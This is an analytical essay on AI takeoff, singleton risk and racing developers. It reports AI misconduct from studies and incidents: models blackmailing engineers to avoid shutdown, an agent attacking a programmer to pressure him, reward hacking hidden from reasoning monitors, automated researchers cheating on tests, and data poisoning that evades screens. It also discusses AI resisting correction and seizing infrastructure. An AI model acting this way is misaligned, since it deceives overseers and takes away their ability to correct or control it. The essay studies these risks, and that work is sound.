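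Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could share much of what they learned. If two AIs see an apple and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. An AI could therefore improve its own code far more easily than sell the improvement to an AI with a different design. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs and then settle on common standards. He also expected AI to need a huge amount of accumulated content, which would favour groups that shared it over projects that started from scratch alone.

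Hanson thought the disagreement came down to how much a system's ability depends on its overall architecture, and how quickly researchers could find better architectures. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. He thought even this was nowhere near enough to overtake the world, and he had seen no sign of insights coming that rapidly in AI research.

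Hanson's side was closer to right about how AI developed. Modern systems learn from a huge amount of human writing, most language models share the transformer design, and the leading developers are large companies that buy their chips from others. Yudkowsky had expected a small group of programmers with unusually deep insight to be enough. But Hanson was wrong to guess that brain emulation would come before human-level AI written by programmers, and no large market in interchangeable pieces of AI minds has appeared. Developers can't simply copy a skill from one model's weights into a model with a different design, and they mostly train their own models from data, much as Yudkowsky described.

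They can get around this barrier by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The two models don't need a common internal language, because one only has to imitate what the other writes. People disagree about how much this helps followers catch up. The Chinese technology commentator 佘 (2026) notes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that some critics attribute the progress of Chinese open models entirely to distillation. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, says the gains in Kimi K3 came mainly from its own architectural work. Its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved again after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, which 佘 regards as a counterexample to the critics. This is some evidence that followers have other ways to catch up, but it doesn't establish how much distillation contributed, because outsiders don't know how well the defences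 worked.

Yudkowsky's condition for a local explosion may also be closer to being met now than in 2008. A leading company still depends on outside chips and published research, but its own AI systems do a growing share of its research. If companies keep those systems and their findings secret, more of the progress each company uses will come from its own work.

### How close are the competitors?

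The leading developers' public models are close in capability. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. In October 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 58, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far such models trail the best closed ones by looking up, for each open model, when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. On 3 December it was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

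Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison based on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

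Raschka's figures show no sign that the leaders are pulling away. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was 71 days behind the leaders at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. But the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in days stays constant. If AI progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a three-month lag now represents as much progress as a six-month lag did before.

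All these comparisons cover released models, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the systems relevant to automated research internally first. Followers may have unreleased models too, so the private lag could be longer or shorter than the public one.

Whether a leader's gains spread also depends on whether it rents out its best AI. *Paths to singleton*, a framework for comparing takeoff scenarios, starts with a company that keeps its algorithms secret but rents out its AI. Rivals with enough money can use that AI to help build their own. They can also concentrate on methods they know work, while the leader has to search through many that fail. Renting out AI therefore makes a single winner less likely.

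The leader could stop renting out its AI and devote it entirely to improving itself. *Paths to singleton* describes this switch from maximising wealth to maximising intelligence as one way to gain an insurmountable lead. The switch would be expensive, and it would make commercial sense only if further research earned more than anything else the company could do. If returns to research fell, the leader would have less reason to continue than its followers would have to catch up. A government could remove this commercial constraint by funding the work.

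### From a lead to control

One objection to a single winner is the size of the rest of the world. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, is fairly convinced by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall's argument that to become a world superpower by improving itself alone, an AI would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their machines and natural resources. Hall argues that it would do better to specialise and sell its services, as ambitious people do. But an AI might not need to outproduce the world to control it. Tomasik thinks that even a human-level AI might take over human infrastructure if it could spread copies of itself across the internet.

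An AI could also gain more from conquest than people do. *Paths to singleton* points out that strong countries and companies usually trade with weaker ones because conquest is expensive and destroys much of what makes the victim valuable, especially its people's willingness to work. An AI that seized a rival's computers could fill them with copies of itself and use them about as well as the rival had, which would help it make further conquests. The weaker parties could respond by policing aggression together or by making their hardware useless to an attacker.

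How quickly research turns into power depends heavily on the field. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. A better way to attack computers needs no new factory, while new missiles, drones and medicines need factories, materials, experiments and people to install or operate them. Chan and colleagues accept that even superintelligent AI might not greatly accelerate technology if these steps stayed slow. Better AI could also strengthen defences, which might make the balance of power more stable.

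A project that was far ahead in software could therefore still face rivals with working armies. Its best chance of winning quickly would be to disable their weapons or communications electronically, or to persuade key people to cooperate. But a plan to disarm a nuclear power has to work almost perfectly, because a few surviving missiles could destroy the data centres the project depends on. This makes it much harder to gain a decisive advantage within weeks than to reach superhuman AI research in that time. These obstacles would protect rivals less if the takeoff stayed secret and the project had a year to prepare.

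Tomasik notes that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to destroy the Soviet Union. A country with the only superintelligence might show similar restraint. But AI could make surveillance and control much easier than they were in the 1940s, so the country might be able to keep its monopoly without a war. Its economy might also outgrow everyone else's.

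Rivals may try to stop the leading project before it takes off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating the world through AI. These states might begin with cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. The paper compares this to nuclear deterrence and calls it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If the threat is credible, whoever is ahead has good reason not to attempt a takeoff alone.

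Sabotage works only if rivals notice the danger in time. Hanson argued that if a takeoff lasted two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unprecedented. A takeoff driven by software alone could happen inside existing data centres, with no new construction visible by satellite. In the three-month example, the leader's software is only 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's at year 3, which looks like ordinary competition. Rivals might wait for clear evidence and act too late, or act early and start a war over a lead that would never have become decisive.

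Hanson worried that even without a takeoff, people who expect the winner to take everything may stop cooperating, hide their work and treat the contest as a war. Yudkowsky answered that such expectations matter only for some technologies. If progress is smooth enough, nobody dominates even when everyone keeps secrets. If it is somewhat steeper, the leader pulls away when projects hoard their discoveries but not when they share them, so the fear of a single winner can help produce one. If progress comes in sudden jumps, one further discovery can give its finder the option of taking over even after years of sharing. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology in the second group and AI in the third.

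The record since then fits the middle group better. Capable AI has come from many advances, several developers have kept pace, and followers have usually caught up within months. A sudden jump in capability could still come, but the present gaps between developers don't suggest one. If AI stays in the middle group, whether one project wins depends partly on choices about secrecy, access to chips and the sale of AI services.

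The government may also make some of these choices instead of the company. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the 2008 debate, expected any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes to nationalise a company with such a lead. The first project to take off could then leave its competitors behind and still not control the result.

Even if a slow takeoff produces several winners, Tomasik expects that a singleton could form in the long run, because one faction may eventually prevail over the others or the factions may agree to cooperate permanently. A ruling AI could program its servants to want to obey, so it would have less reason than a human ruler to fear rebellion. An agreement between factions with different goals would be less secure because it could later break down.

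Yudkowsky also argued that AI systems could leave people behind even if no single system pulled ahead of the rest. They could trade improvements that human brains can't use, until people had almost nothing left to offer them. He thought that AIs with no concern for people would then easily agree to cut people out. Hanson replied that the AIs would still rely on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace with one another, and that exterminating people would put those institutions at risk. On Hanson's account, the AIs would have a reason not to attack people who already own property, but this would offer people little protection if the AIs could agree on new rules that covered only themselves.

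## Why would the AI's own values decide the outcome?

Suppose an AI comes out of a hard takeoff with a decisive strategic advantage and does not simply follow orders. What happens next depends on the AI's goals, whoever built it and whoever expected to control it. The argument that this could end very badly has five premises:

1. An AI can be extremely capable and have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give it reasons to gain resources and to resist change.
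3. A capable AI protects its goals when it modifies itself.
4. Human values are complex, so an AI whose values are slightly wrong could destroy most of what people care about.
5. A hard takeoff leaves people no time to correct the mistake.

Yudkowsky and others worked out this argument in the 2000s, when they expected programmers to design an AI's goals by hand. Companies now train AI on human writing, which weakens some of the premises more than others.

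### Capable does not mean kind

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that resentment is a product of human evolution, which made us want to hit back when someone hits us. An AI would have that urge only if its makers or its training had put it there. The same reasoning applies to kindness, which an AI would not acquire just by becoming cleverer. Many people nonetheless expect a superintelligent AI either to be wise and kind or to resent its makers.

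Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, searched for positions that favoured its own side. If its programmers had reversed one sign in its scoring, it would have searched just as skilfully for ways to lose.

This shows only that a capable AI with terrible goals is possible. Companies shape an AI's goals by training it on an enormous amount of human writing and then training it further to be helpful, and the resulting models mostly behave well. Owain Evans, who studies how training changes models' behaviour, counts this as a success for existing methods, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him.

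Evans also thinks these methods are nowhere near reliable enough for future systems that will make much more important decisions. In one of his experiments, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A hidden bias like this does limited harm in a chatbot, but it could do far more in an AI that advised governments or designed its own successor.

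Agents have also behaved worse than this. Anthropic (2026) describes failures it found in simulations designed to expose them, with models from six companies. It also cites a real case in which an agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind. The simulations don't measure how common such behaviour is, but a single failure might be disastrous if the AI had a decisive advantage.

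### Reasons to gain resources and resist change

In a scenario Yudkowsky discussed in 2001, an AI is given the task of settling the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. The AI turns the solar system into computers to work on the problem, killing everyone in the process. It isn't hostile to people, but their bodies and the planet they live on are material it can use.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) attributes this danger to indifference, not malice. People need energy to survive, and an AI with almost any ambitious goal could find another use for that energy. Such an AI would also have reason to protect itself and its goal. An AI trying to prove a theorem, for example, can't finish if someone switches it off or changes its goal to writing poetry.

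An unsafe AI would have a reason to behave well until it was powerful enough to resist. Good behaviour in tests would therefore be weak evidence about an AI's goals, because a safe AI and a patient unsafe one would both pass.

Models have already shown some signs of self-protection in tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that in 2025 models across the industry sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. The models may have been acting out a familiar kind of story about AI rather than trying to survive, but a capable agent that acted out that story with real tools could do just as much damage.

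A more basic objection is that the argument assumes the AI pursues one goal in every situation, and a language model may not have such a goal. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* suggests that a model infers from context which role to play and may switch between an aligned role and a misaligned one. Such a model would have no lasting goal to gather resources for.

But the same post argues that role-switching would make misalignment more worrying. Subtle, unintended cues could trigger a switch, and testers might dismiss rare failures as noise. If a model took the wrong role in one session out of 1,000, a company running a million copies would have about 1,000 misbehaving copies at any time. During a takeoff, some of them would be helping to train the next model.

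A model's bad behaviours may also be more connected than the objection implies. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that different kinds of narrow training push models towards a shared internal pattern of general misalignment. They argue that this broad pattern is more stable than a narrow one. A model with no single goal might therefore still pick up many bad habits together.

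### Would an AI keep its goals as it improved?

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He doesn't want to kill people and knows what the pill would do, so he refuses it. Yudkowsky and colleagues use this example to argue that most goals should survive self-modification. An AI deciding whether to rewrite part of itself judges the change by the goals it has now. It rejects a change that would make it pursue something else, because less of what it currently wants would then happen. The same reasoning applies equally to an AI with terrible goals.

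This argument assumes that the AI can correctly predict the effect of each change. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine an AI that makes a million successive changes to its code. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of altering its goals, the goals would have only a 37% chance of surviving them all.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written during the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described what he considered the default case. Researchers with only a shallow understanding of minds build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and some of the changes that make it more capable also shift its values. Eventually it becomes capable enough to guarantee that further changes won't alter its values, which are then fixed permanently. Those values might match neither what its builders intended nor what the AI wanted at the start.

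Yudkowsky hoped for a case in which the builders understand the AI deeply and it makes only changes guaranteed to preserve its values. The guarantee has to hold through a billion changes in a row. For a 99% chance of that, the risk of failure per change can be no higher than about one in 100 billion. Trial and error could hardly establish a risk that low, because 95% confidence would take about 300 billion independent trials without a failure. Yudkowsky said that testing was not enough, and wanted the guarantee to cover how the AI chooses its actions.

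No company can offer a guarantee like this for a trained model, whose values depend on billions of weights. A model that trained a successor couldn't be sure what values the successor would have, so it might refuse to train one, as Gandhi might refuse an unlabelled pill. An AI's own caution could therefore slow a takeoff, but only if the AI had a say in whether to train a successor. If people ordered the training anyway, or the AI decided to take the risk, its values could drift as they do in Yudkowsky's default case.

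An AI that protects its goals from accidents would also protect them from its programmers. In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should treat its goals as its best guess about what is good, rather than as correct by definition. It would then treat a programmer's correction as useful evidence. But once the AI could predict everything the programmers might say, it would learn nothing new from their corrections. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed AI to act on the corrections it predicted, but the programmers would have little way of checking that it had predicted them correctly.

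### Why nearly right might not be good enough

Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that human values are extremely complicated and that we can't see this just by looking into our own minds. An AI given a decent-sounding goal like "make people happy" could achieve it by drugging everyone.

How much value a small error destroys depends on how the parts of a good life combine. Suppose there are ten equally important parts, such as freedom, friendship and variety, and an AI secures nine of them perfectly but ignores the tenth. If the parts add up, the AI achieves 90% of the possible value. If they multiply, so that a life with no freedom is worth nothing however pleasant it is, the AI achieves nothing. In that case, even an AI that secured 90% of every part would achieve only about 35% of the possible value, because ten factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.35.

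An AI that ignored freedom would do more harm the more capable it was. A weak one would leave most freedom in place because it couldn't do much about it. A superintelligence could remove freedom whenever that helped with one of the other nine parts of human values. But nobody has shown that human values multiply like this, and they may well do so only in extreme cases. An error would also do less harm if the AI left people enough control to fix it.

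Giving an AI an exact copy of today's values could also be a mistake. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an AI with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They also note that most random changes to its values would be worse than no change. This problem partly motivates coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal in which the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

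In the early version of this worry, programmers would have to explain human values to a machine from scratch. Language models have largely removed that difficulty. They were trained on an enormous amount of writing about happiness, and can easily explain why drugging everyone would be a terrible way to achieve it.

A model can understand human values without acting on them. Hubinger and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real coding environments. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious people, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the study. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but such tests are a poor guide to what a model will do as an agent.

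Nothing suggests that training erased the model's knowledge of what people value. It changed how the model used that knowledge, and further training can reverse the change. In another experiment, researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then fully suppressed the misalignment with only 200 harmless training samples. Evans thinks that good behaviour learned in one area may spread to others, just as bad behaviour does. Because models now understand human concepts, giving them good values is much easier than it seemed in 2010, but further training can still move a model away from those values.

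### Can people correct each generation?

People can usually fix a flawed AI model by retraining or replacing it. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could prevent this, because a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later AI.

AI models already help make their successors. According to Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), Anthropic also uses existing Claude models to assess whether new ones are aligned. Flaws could pass from one model to the next, but each new generation is also a chance to remove them.

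Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of ending up with worse values than the one before. The chance of getting through 100 generations without this happening is only 37%. If audits catch nine out of ten bad models before they can train a successor, that chance rises to 90%. So correction can work very well, as long as the audits stay reliable as the models become more capable.

Some evidence suggests that audits can work. Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's methods on two normal models and three that they had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained for sabotage and flagged neither of the normal ones. But the researchers had not trained the three to hide what they were doing, and five models is a small sample.

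AI can also help correct alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to find training methods that reduced ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods reduced them significantly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full account of the work, also reports a much larger test, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples and brought its alignment scores close to those of the released model.

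Those scores cover only the ten failures in the study. In 2.4% of 1,601 runs, the automated researchers cheated, for example by secretly using test data. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, and a takeoff would involve a lot of further training.

Less familiar failures are harder to catch. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that Claude, on their instructions, produced training data that passed a screen similar to Anthropic's but still made a small research model misaligned. Claude had the advantage of being able to practise against the screen, and Anthropic has other defences. The result shows that one model can damage another's values through data that looks harmless, which is what Ord's corrupting AI would need to do. It is not evidence that Claude would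 do this unprompted.

Developers also check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, and training can make this reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for cheating also covered the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task, rose by 26%, while talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%.

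The model left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. If an AI company relied on such reasoning to decide whether a model was fit to train its successor, it could approve a model that had merely stopped mentioning its cheating.

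Even when a failure has visible effects, people may be slow to find it. By October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed several incidents in which its agents acted outside their intended scope. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company discovered two it called "critical" only months later. A hard takeoff could be over in that time. Large training runs still take months, so people have a reasonable chance of correcting the failures they find before the next generation arrives. If each generation took only a week, they would have to either check much faster or let models train successors without a proper audit.

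### A pause before takeoff

In 2001 Yudkowsky noticed that a takeoff could begin before an AI's values were ready for it. A takeoff becomes possible once the AI has enough computing power and can rewrite its own code well enough, whether or not its values are good. He therefore proposed a "controlled ascent", in which the AI would delay its takeoff while the programmers caught up.

For a primitive AI, this could be as simple as a counter. Suppose the AI normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, it stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers. If the count reaches 51,000 anyway, it saves its state and shuts down. The program checks the counter after every improvement, because an AI on a fast computer could improve a great deal in an hour. Another version counts the improvements since a programmer last approved the AI's progress. The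 programmers could take a two-week holiday without setting it off, since the count would reach only 14,000 at the normal pace.

Yudkowsky called the counter a makeshift safeguard. It could miss a takeoff made up of a few very large improvements, and the AI might mistake the counter for a bug and remove it. A more advanced AI would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement, and might not accept this unless it saw a good reason. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI itself to believe that too much growth without outside guidance could ruin its values.

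Yudkowsky acknowledged that this creates a problem, because an AI that fully understood why it should pause would probably have good enough values to carry on without pausing. He answered that an AI needs much less understanding to accept its programmers' warning that it may be mistaken. A pause could therefore help with an AI that was too simple to object or already willing to listen, but not with a capable AI that had the wrong goals and knew how to protect them. Even with a cooperative AI, Yudkowsky expected to be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during the pause.

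Unlike the programmers he imagined, AI companies could still pause without the current model's agreement, because people decide whether to start each large training run. The companies would lose this advantage if they let AI systems start the runs themselves.

Companies would still have to decide when to pause, and Yudkowsky's threshold of 50 times the normal pace would be far too high for the accelerating growth curve worked out earlier (p = 1.25). Measured in doublings of software efficiency, progress on that curve reaches twice its original pace almost three years before the curve becomes vertical, but reaches 50 times that pace only six weeks before.

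On this curve, Anthropic's early warning threshold of twice the earlier pace would therefore leave much more time to act, though a threshold that low is also more likely to produce false alarms.

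## Does it matter who builds it if no one can align it?

A company that gets early warning of a takeoff still has to decide whether to stop. A careful company might stop where a reckless one would carry on, which is why many people want the careful one to be ahead. Others reply that it makes little difference which company builds a superintelligence, because none of them knows how to align one.

### Two positions

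Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the builder's care makes almost no difference. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky argue that developers train AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them, so they can't choose what goals a superintelligence will end up with. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no reason to keep people alive, even if its builder had excellent intentions.

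In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But nobody has that textbook, and a mistake with a superintelligence could kill the people who would have learned from it. He would settle for any method with a significant chance of leaving some survivors.

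In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky attributed his pessimism to the technical problem rather than to poor coordination. Even if a handful of projects cooperated perfectly, he said, they could not prevent somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or two years later. On this view, a few cautious companies can only delay the disaster a little.

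The leading companies think that care matters a great deal. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that there is a "gigantic difference" between how AI will go with little attention to safety and how it will go with an obsession with it. In an essay two months earlier, he had argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a company spokesperson said that Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

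This argument assumes somebody will build superintelligence whatever the careful company does. If nobody else were going to, the careful company could wait until it knew how to do so safely.

### Where they disagree

The two sides disagree about how likely alignment is to succeed and how much the builder's care changes the odds. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* traces this to different views of how suddenly AI will become more capable. Yudkowsky, Soares and the alignment researcher John Wentworth think AI's abilities will jump sharply once it reaches general intelligence, leaving people only one attempt at alignment. Christiano and the staff of the major companies do not share this view.

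If AI ability jumps, a careful builder can do everything right with weaker systems and still learn little about the first dangerous one. If ability rises smoothly, each generation is only slightly harder to align than the last, so a careful builder can find failures while they are still survivable and use each generation to help align the next.

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether anyone can align a self-improving AI. Existing methods make today's models behave well most of the time, but nobody has tried them on a system that can outwit its testers. Yudkowsky expects the methods to fail at that point, so their success before then is not evidence against his view.

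Companies differ in how careful they are. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave three AI companies failing grades for safety: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. These rankings can change quickly, and xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh. But the reviewers graded what companies do, and nobody knows how much a better grade improves the chance of aligning a superintelligence. The company with the best testing could still lack an alignment method that works.

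### What is a careful builder worth?

Suppose a careful builder has a 60% chance of aligning its superintelligence and a careless one has a 30% chance, a difference, d, of 30 percentage points. If one of the two will certainly build it and nothing else changes, choosing the careful one is worth d × V, where V is how much better a good outcome is than a disaster.

But the careful builder has to race to be first, which may make everyone hurry. If x is how much the extra racing lowers the chance of a good outcome, the net value is (d − x)V, which is negative whenever x is larger than d. Raising the stakes, V, increases the size of the gain or loss but can't turn a loss into a gain.

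A careful company that joins the race may lose it. If joining adds w to the chance that a careful builder comes first, the net value of joining is (wd − x)V. The table shows how much added risk would cancel the benefit in three cases.

| | Careful builder's chance | Careless builder's chance | d | Break-even x if joining guarantees a careful winner (w = 100%) | Break-even x if w = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
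| Alignment is nearly impossible | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 1 point | 0.25 points |
| Alignment is hard but achievable | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 30 points | 7.5 points |
| Alignment is easy | 99% | 96% | 3 points | 3 points | 0.75 points |

The builder's care matters most in the middle row. If alignment is nearly impossible, d can't be larger than the careful builder's small chance of success. If alignment is easy, even careless builders usually succeed, so d is small there too.

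Racing could do harm even in the top row, where it can't reduce the 2% chance of success by much, because it could make a government halt less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares think things could still go well if governments stopped everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to align it. If one more serious competitor made such a halt even two points less likely, and the halt would have ended well, the loss would be twice the careful builder's whole advantage. A company that thinks governments will never agree to a halt would count this loss as zero, so the two sides also disagree about what is politically possible.

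Anthropic's history shows how concern about safety can lead people to start another competing lab. According to Nolan, seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that starting a "safety-first" company that then competed on capabilities brought powerful AI so much closer that nothing the founders did later could compensate. Its author says it is not a balanced analysis. The claim is also hard to test, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

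Safety work also takes time, and a builder with a three-month lead can spend at most three extra months on it before a rival catches up. If the work takes a year, the builder has to skip most of it or lose the lead, and in either case d is smaller than the builder's good intentions would suggest. The leading public models are only a few points apart on benchmarks, so a lead could easily be too short for the work.

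### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how much safety competing teams would give up for speed. In the model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

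A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a small amount, ε:

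- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be riskier. This costs ε/n.

The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams, n is the number of teams, and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. The chance of disaster therefore rises with enmity and the number of teams, and falls as skill matters more.

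Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
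| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk because it lets teams react to a close race, which they can't do when nobody knows who is ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader takes only 30% of full precautions, because if it took more, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

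There are exceptions. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. More teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and they are less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

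The model is very simple, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and they go straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to one another over time. In the model, safety always slows a team down, whereas Anthropic's "race to the top" depends on customers and employees rewarding safety.

The model's most important assumption for Yudkowsky's argument is that full precautions guarantee success. If they gave only a 2% chance of success, a race would nearly always end in disaster even if everyone took them. The model therefore shows how competition can waste a good chance of success, but it doesn't establish that there is one.

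All the teams in the model also have the same motives, so none represents the careful developer in Anthropic's argument. Adding one shows how distrust alone can drive a race. Suppose a team has no enmity, but believes that its own AI has a 60% chance of success and its rival's has 30%. It then gains 0.3 by winning instead of its rival, the same as if it felt an enmity of 0.5 towards an equally careful rival. If each team believes that it is the careful one, they can all skimp on safety even though they want the same outcome.

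OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called the rivalry between the major developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war", NPR reports. He said this was bad and that more caution was needed. In the model, some of that uncertainty would make the race safer. Real companies, though, may respond to it by overestimating their rivals' unreleased systems.

### Six requirements for a builder

Someone who thinks care matters needs a way to recognise a careful builder. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists six things a project would need before anyone could trust it to build AGI. Yudkowsky wrote the list in 2017, and MIRI published it five years later. The last column of the table suggests what an outsider could look for.

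| Requirement | What it means | Evidence that a project meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people with final authority understand the danger and would stop if necessary | Past delays that cost the project money or its lead, and an overseer that the founders and investors can't remove |
| Research closure | The project can keep dangerous discoveries to itself | Important findings that stayed inside until the project chose to share them |
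| Strong operational security | Thieves and foreign spies can't take the code or the model | Expert teams with a government's resources try to break in and fail |
| Common good commitment | The project would use the AI for everyone's benefit, not its own | Limits on the owners' use of the AI that outsiders can enforce |
| Alignment mindset | The staff look for the ways their own safety plan could fail | Written predictions of how new models will go wrong, and launches that the project cancelled because of doubts |
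| Requisite resources | The project has enough money, chips and people to stay in front | A lead longer than the safety work will take |

In 2017 MIRI said that no existing project met all these conditions. It also wanted the winning project to have a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. This fits the public-information version of the race model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

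Security is one of the easier requirements to check, and the companies may well have failed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, told Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that security staff at the leading companies assumed Chinese spies had already got in and could take what they wanted. He said the measures most likely to stop them would slow the companies down too much. This account is second-hand and more than a year old, so security may have improved. If it hasn't, a less careful developer may get any dangerous model that a careful company develops.

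Money is no longer the main obstacle for the largest companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 public offering and another $26 billion privately. But its rivals are also rich, so this doesn't give it a long lead.

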